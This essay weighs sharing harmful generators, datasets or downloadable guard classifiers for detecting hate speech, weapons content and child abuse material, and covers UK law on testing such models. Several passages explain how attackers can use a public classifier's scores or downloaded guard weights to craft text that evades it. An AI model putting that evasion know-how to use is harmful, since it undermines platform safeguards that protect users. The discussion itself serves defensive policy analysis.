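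RoBERTa, trained on samples of GPT-2's output, detected text from the largest GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy. It also did consistently better than a GPT-2 of similar capacity trained for the same task. This partly contradicts Zellers and colleagues, who had argued that the best defence against a generator is the generator itself. In these tests, a defender did better with samples and an unrelated public model than by relying on GPT-2's weights.

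Some research did need GPT-2's weights and could not have been done with a file of samples from the original model. One of OpenAI's four research partners, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it quickly picked up the ideology of each. Grover's detector missed most of the fine-tuned models' text. But it almost never flagged human text, so the team argued that if it flagged even 1% or 2% of a network's posts, that would be reasonable grounds for suspicion.

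### Sharing data, rules or access

Hartvigsen and colleagues published ToxiGen's statements, the code, the example sentences used in the prompts, the human ratings and two trained classifiers. The generator, GPT-3, was available only through OpenAI's API, but other researchers could check the labels without it. Cheremetiev and colleagues did so and found that annotators considered far fewer of the statements hateful than the prompt labels suggested.

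Attackers could also use the release. In a sample of 792 machine-written sentences, 90% could pass for human writing, and the ALICE sentences were selected to evade a classifier. Someone could post the statements as they are or fine-tune a model on them, which took only 6,000 texts in the ToxiLab experiment. Still, a fixed collection can't produce new replies to a victim or comments on today's news, and a platform can block exact copies.

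Dangerous instructions are different, because a correct answer about making a weapon is itself dangerous. A company with such data can't safely publish the harmful half. It can publish the rules, as Sharma and colleagues did with their example rules for chemical weapons, and HaloGuard shows that another team can build a classifier using the same kind of method. Solaiman warns that technical papers and training code can also help people build harmful systems. The risk from publishing a classifier's rules seems small, since an attacker already knows that weapons are forbidden.

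Developers can require people to apply for a dataset or model weights, but they can't control what happens after the download. Solaiman calls this kind of restriction technically unreliable, because researchers share files within their own circles and the developer can't see them do it, though she still thinks it is a useful barrier. Staged release can fail in the same way. The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its first hosted release.

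Query access gives the developer more control. The developer can limit how much text each user generates, watch for suspicious patterns and revoke access. Those limits would have made it harder to flood a forum, as Kilcher's bots did. But outsiders can't examine the model's internal state, and may not be able to retrain it. They can still sometimes work out more than the developer has disclosed. For example, researchers used public test software to estimate the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API.

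### Guard models that anyone can download

Giving defenders a finished classifier saves them the most work. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 20 and 120 billion parameters, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. An operator gives the model a written policy and a text to classify, and gets back a decision and the reasoning for it. A gaming forum could write a rule about discussing cheats and change it the next day without retraining the model.

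Both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard beat GPT-5's reasoning model on OpenAI's internal test, which required a model to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. OpenAI found this surprising given the models' small size. They did slightly worse than GPT-5 on ToxicChat. In Lenin and colleagues' comparison, some other open guards, including HaloGuard 2.0 and Qwen3Guard, did slightly better than gpt-oss-safeguard.

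The main drawback is that reading a policy and reasoning about every post takes too much computing for a large platform. OpenAI has the same problem with its internal version, Safety Reasoner, so in some areas it first uses small classifiers to pick out content worth a closer look. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing in some launches. A platform with less money could have the guard label a sample of its own posts and train a small classifier on the results, without using a harmful generator.

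A published guard also helps people who want to evade it. For example, ToxiGen's ALICE method used the scores of HateBERT, a public classifier, to generate sentences that HateBERT misclassified more often. An attacker could do the same with any downloadable guard without sending the platform any test messages. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this risk when OpenAI published its GPT-2 detector.

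Operators can make evasion harder by retraining the public guard on private examples. A guard that reads a policy may be harder still to evade, because an attacker who has the weights may not have the platform's exact instructions. Nobody seems to have measured how much that helps. Even if it helps little, a leaked or published classifier can't write abuse on its own, so the attacker still has to find a generator.

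### When the examples get old

One objection to sharing data instead of models is that a fixed dataset becomes outdated. OpenAI's experiments with GPT-2 show how quickly this can happen. The table gives the accuracy of RoBERTa detectors trained on one kind of GPT-2 text and tested on another. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Training text | Test text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-2, nucleus sampling | Largest GPT-2, nucleus sampling | 79% |
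| Largest GPT-2, nucleus sampling | Largest GPT-2, nucleus sampling | 96% |
| Largest GPT-2, nucleus sampling | Smallest GPT-2, nucleus sampling | 97% |
| Largest GPT-2, 40 likeliest tokens only | Largest GPT-2, all tokens allowed | 50% |

A detector can become useless when the attacker changes one setting on the same generator. The dataset's publisher can prevent much of this by choosing the samples well. The detector trained on nucleus samples from the largest model scored at least 94% on all 12 combinations of model size and sampling method. Solaiman and colleagues also found that mixing sampling methods in the training data helped detect text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2.

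Weights become outdated too. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and kept using the original model as the detector, accuracy fell to 76%. A copy of GPT-4chan still writes like 4chan users did from 2016 to 2019, when its training posts were written. Its owner could retrain it on newer posts, but could instead use those posts to train a classifier directly.

One advantage of weights is that a defender can generate new samples with other settings without waiting for the publisher. Regular releases of fresh samples would meet most of the same need. A published recipe would go further, because defenders could run it on whichever models attackers have started using. These measurements are all about authorship, and a threat is still a threat whichever model writes it, so they probably overstate how fast examples of harm become outdated.

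### Checking a classifier without its training data

Critics can also object that outsiders can't reproduce a classifier whose examples came from a private model. That is true of Anthropic's classifiers, and also of Perez and colleagues' red-teaming experiments, which used Gopher, a model Solaiman lists as fully closed.

Publishing the generator would only partly solve the reproducibility problem. A generator that samples at random writes different text on every run, so another team would get a similar but not identical dataset. They would need the original examples to rebuild the original classifier. Researchers who want to reproduce the work should therefore ask for the dataset before the generator's weights.

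Auditing is easier than reproducing, because an auditor can learn a lot just by sending test cases. Röttger and colleagues found, without access to the weights or training data, that Google's Perspective wrongly flagged most posts that quoted hate in order to condemn it. Such an audit can't trace the mistake to its cause or check whether the test cases were already in the training data. To do that, an independent auditor would need to see the private training examples, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement.

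The developer shouldn't choose the auditors alone, because a company that grants access can withdraw it from people who publish embarrassing results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access to a model, partly so that auditors don't have to fear losing access. The proposal concerns general-purpose models, but it would suit harmful generators at least as well, since far fewer people should have them.

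### Who gets left out

Restricted access tends to favour large organisations and the people they already know. All four of OpenAI's partners for GPT-2 were American universities or institutes, and each agreement took extensive negotiation. A volunteer moderator in Nairobi would have had little chance of getting access. Solaiman adds that large AI companies are mostly in Western countries, although people use their systems everywhere, and that whoever controls access gains power by deciding who gets it.

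This is a good argument for sharing more, but a weaker one for sharing harmful generators, because a small platform with a generator would still have to produce examples, check the labels, train a classifier and run it. With a finished guard, the platform could skip most of those steps. OpenAI developed gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST, which Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* describes as a $27 million nonprofit that builds open safety tools for platforms without access to commercial ones.

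Defenders who use open guards still depend on large companies, which choose what to release and when to stop. Small platforms also have to pay for the computing. But small teams can build good guards themselves, as Astroware did with HaloGuard.

Languages with little data may be the best case for open weights. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* points out that a published multilingual model can apply what it learned in one language to another with too few texts. But that argument is about a general-purpose model. Researchers working on Ukrainian or Portuguese hate speech need a model that knows the language well, and ToxSyn-PT, for example, came from a small commercial chatbot.

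### Where making the examples is a crime

Child sexual abuse material is the extreme case, because creating or possessing it is illegal in the UK, even if a machine made it. Classifiers for it exist even though developers can't generate training examples as a hate speech researcher would.

Thorn, an American child safety organisation, sells trained classifiers to online platforms. Thorn's *Introducing Safer Predict* explains that it trained its image and video classifiers on confirmed abuse material from trusted partners, including the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports from the public and companies through its CyberTipline. Thorn trained its text classifier on confirmed messages about exploitation. Platforms get the classifiers' predictions without needing the training data.

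The classifier is meant to find material that nobody has catalogued. UK police keep a database of millions of known files, and border officers can scan a device for matches in about 15 seconds, but that scan can't recognise a new image. Thorn reports that one alert from its classifier at the photo site Flickr led to 2,000 previously unverified images and the rescue of a child. Thorn sells the classifier and its account includes no error rates, so the case shows that such a classifier can work but not how often it fails.

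Detection in this field therefore doesn't depend on a generator, public or private. The comparison with hate speech has limits, though. Reports from platforms and the public give authorised bodies a steady supply of confirmed examples, which doesn't exist for a new kind of harm. The examples also record real abuse, so nobody would choose to get training data this way if the material did not already exist.

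The law has made it harder to test AI models than to train classifiers. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that developers could not directly check whether their models would produce illegal images and had to rely on imperfect indirect methods. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that a tester who accidentally produced such an image could be committing an offence.

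The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* addresses this in two ways:

- Section 72 makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed for producing this material, with up to five years in prison. Parallel sections cover Scotland and Northern Ireland. As of August 2026, none of them had come into force.
- Section 111 lets the government write regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution. It came into force on 29 June 2026.

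Section 111 doesn't protect testers until the government makes regulations, which it doesn't appear to have done yet. Parliament would have to approve the regulations first, according to a government memorandum published by the UK Parliament. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says the government could authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. AISI is helping to design the conditions, which should prevent leaks and protect the testers' wellbeing.

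Even then, the defence would cover only testing, which the Act defines as finding out whether a technology was made to produce prohibited material or could produce it. Generating images to train a classifier doesn't seem to fit that definition. Someone building a detector might try to use the separate defence in section 72 for people who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but they would have to prove that this was their purpose, and making the images is a separate offence.

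The UK is about to rely more on classifiers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that the regulator Ofcom finalised rules in November 2026 that would require large platforms to look for previously unseen abuse material in content that users share publicly. The rules would apply from February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

Auditing is as difficult here as it is with private generators, because ordinary researchers can't lawfully assemble a test set. In separate advice on detection tools, Ofcom favoured audit-based accreditation and rejected compulsory independent testing for now, citing legal, technical and cost problems, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). So even a state regulator hasn't found an easy way for outsiders to test such a classifier. This supports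 the critics' complaint about private data, but nobody would address it here by publishing the data or a generator.

### What one more generator adds

Anyone can now download capable general-purpose models, and several of them write hate speech when prompted. Another harmful generator therefore matters only to the extent that it does something those models can't, or makes producing hate speech much easier.

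OpenAI faced an early version of this question with GPT-2. Before it released the largest model, students at two universities had built similar ones, and one group published theirs. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy would no longer stop a motivated attacker. OpenAI had also monitored public forums and found some talk of misuse but no sign of anyone building a working tool. That is weak evidence about skilled attackers, such as governments, who don't plan operations on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues also warned that an easy-to-use interface could let people with no technical skill misuse the model.

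The trade in image generators suggests that attackers value specialised models even when general ones are free. The UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that offenders adapt off-the-shelf models to produce abuse images and sell the adapted versions at a significant profit. Buyers presumably wouldn't pay if the free models served them equally well. This is why the new offence targets the adapted generator, not the general-purpose model it came from.

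Hateful text is a less clear case. Ordinary open models wrote most of the hateful texts in *PersonaHate*, so another English-language hate generator would probably add little for a defender or for an attacker who can write a prompt. A generator would add more if it could imitate a community or write in a language that ordinary models handle badly. A frontier model that answered questions about weapons could add far more, because free models answer them less well.

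The benefit to defenders and the harm from attackers tend to rise together, but their needs differ. A defender can get most of the benefit from a large, varied set of examples or a classifier trained on them, while an attacker who wants to harass people in live conversations needs a model that can keep writing replies. A team with an unusually good generator could first publish a sample of its output and see whether other people's classifiers get better at handling human-written posts. If they do, defenders have what they need. Otherwise, it is hard to see why the team should publish the weights for defenders' sake unless someone can name an experiment that requires them, and even then restricted access would usually be enough.
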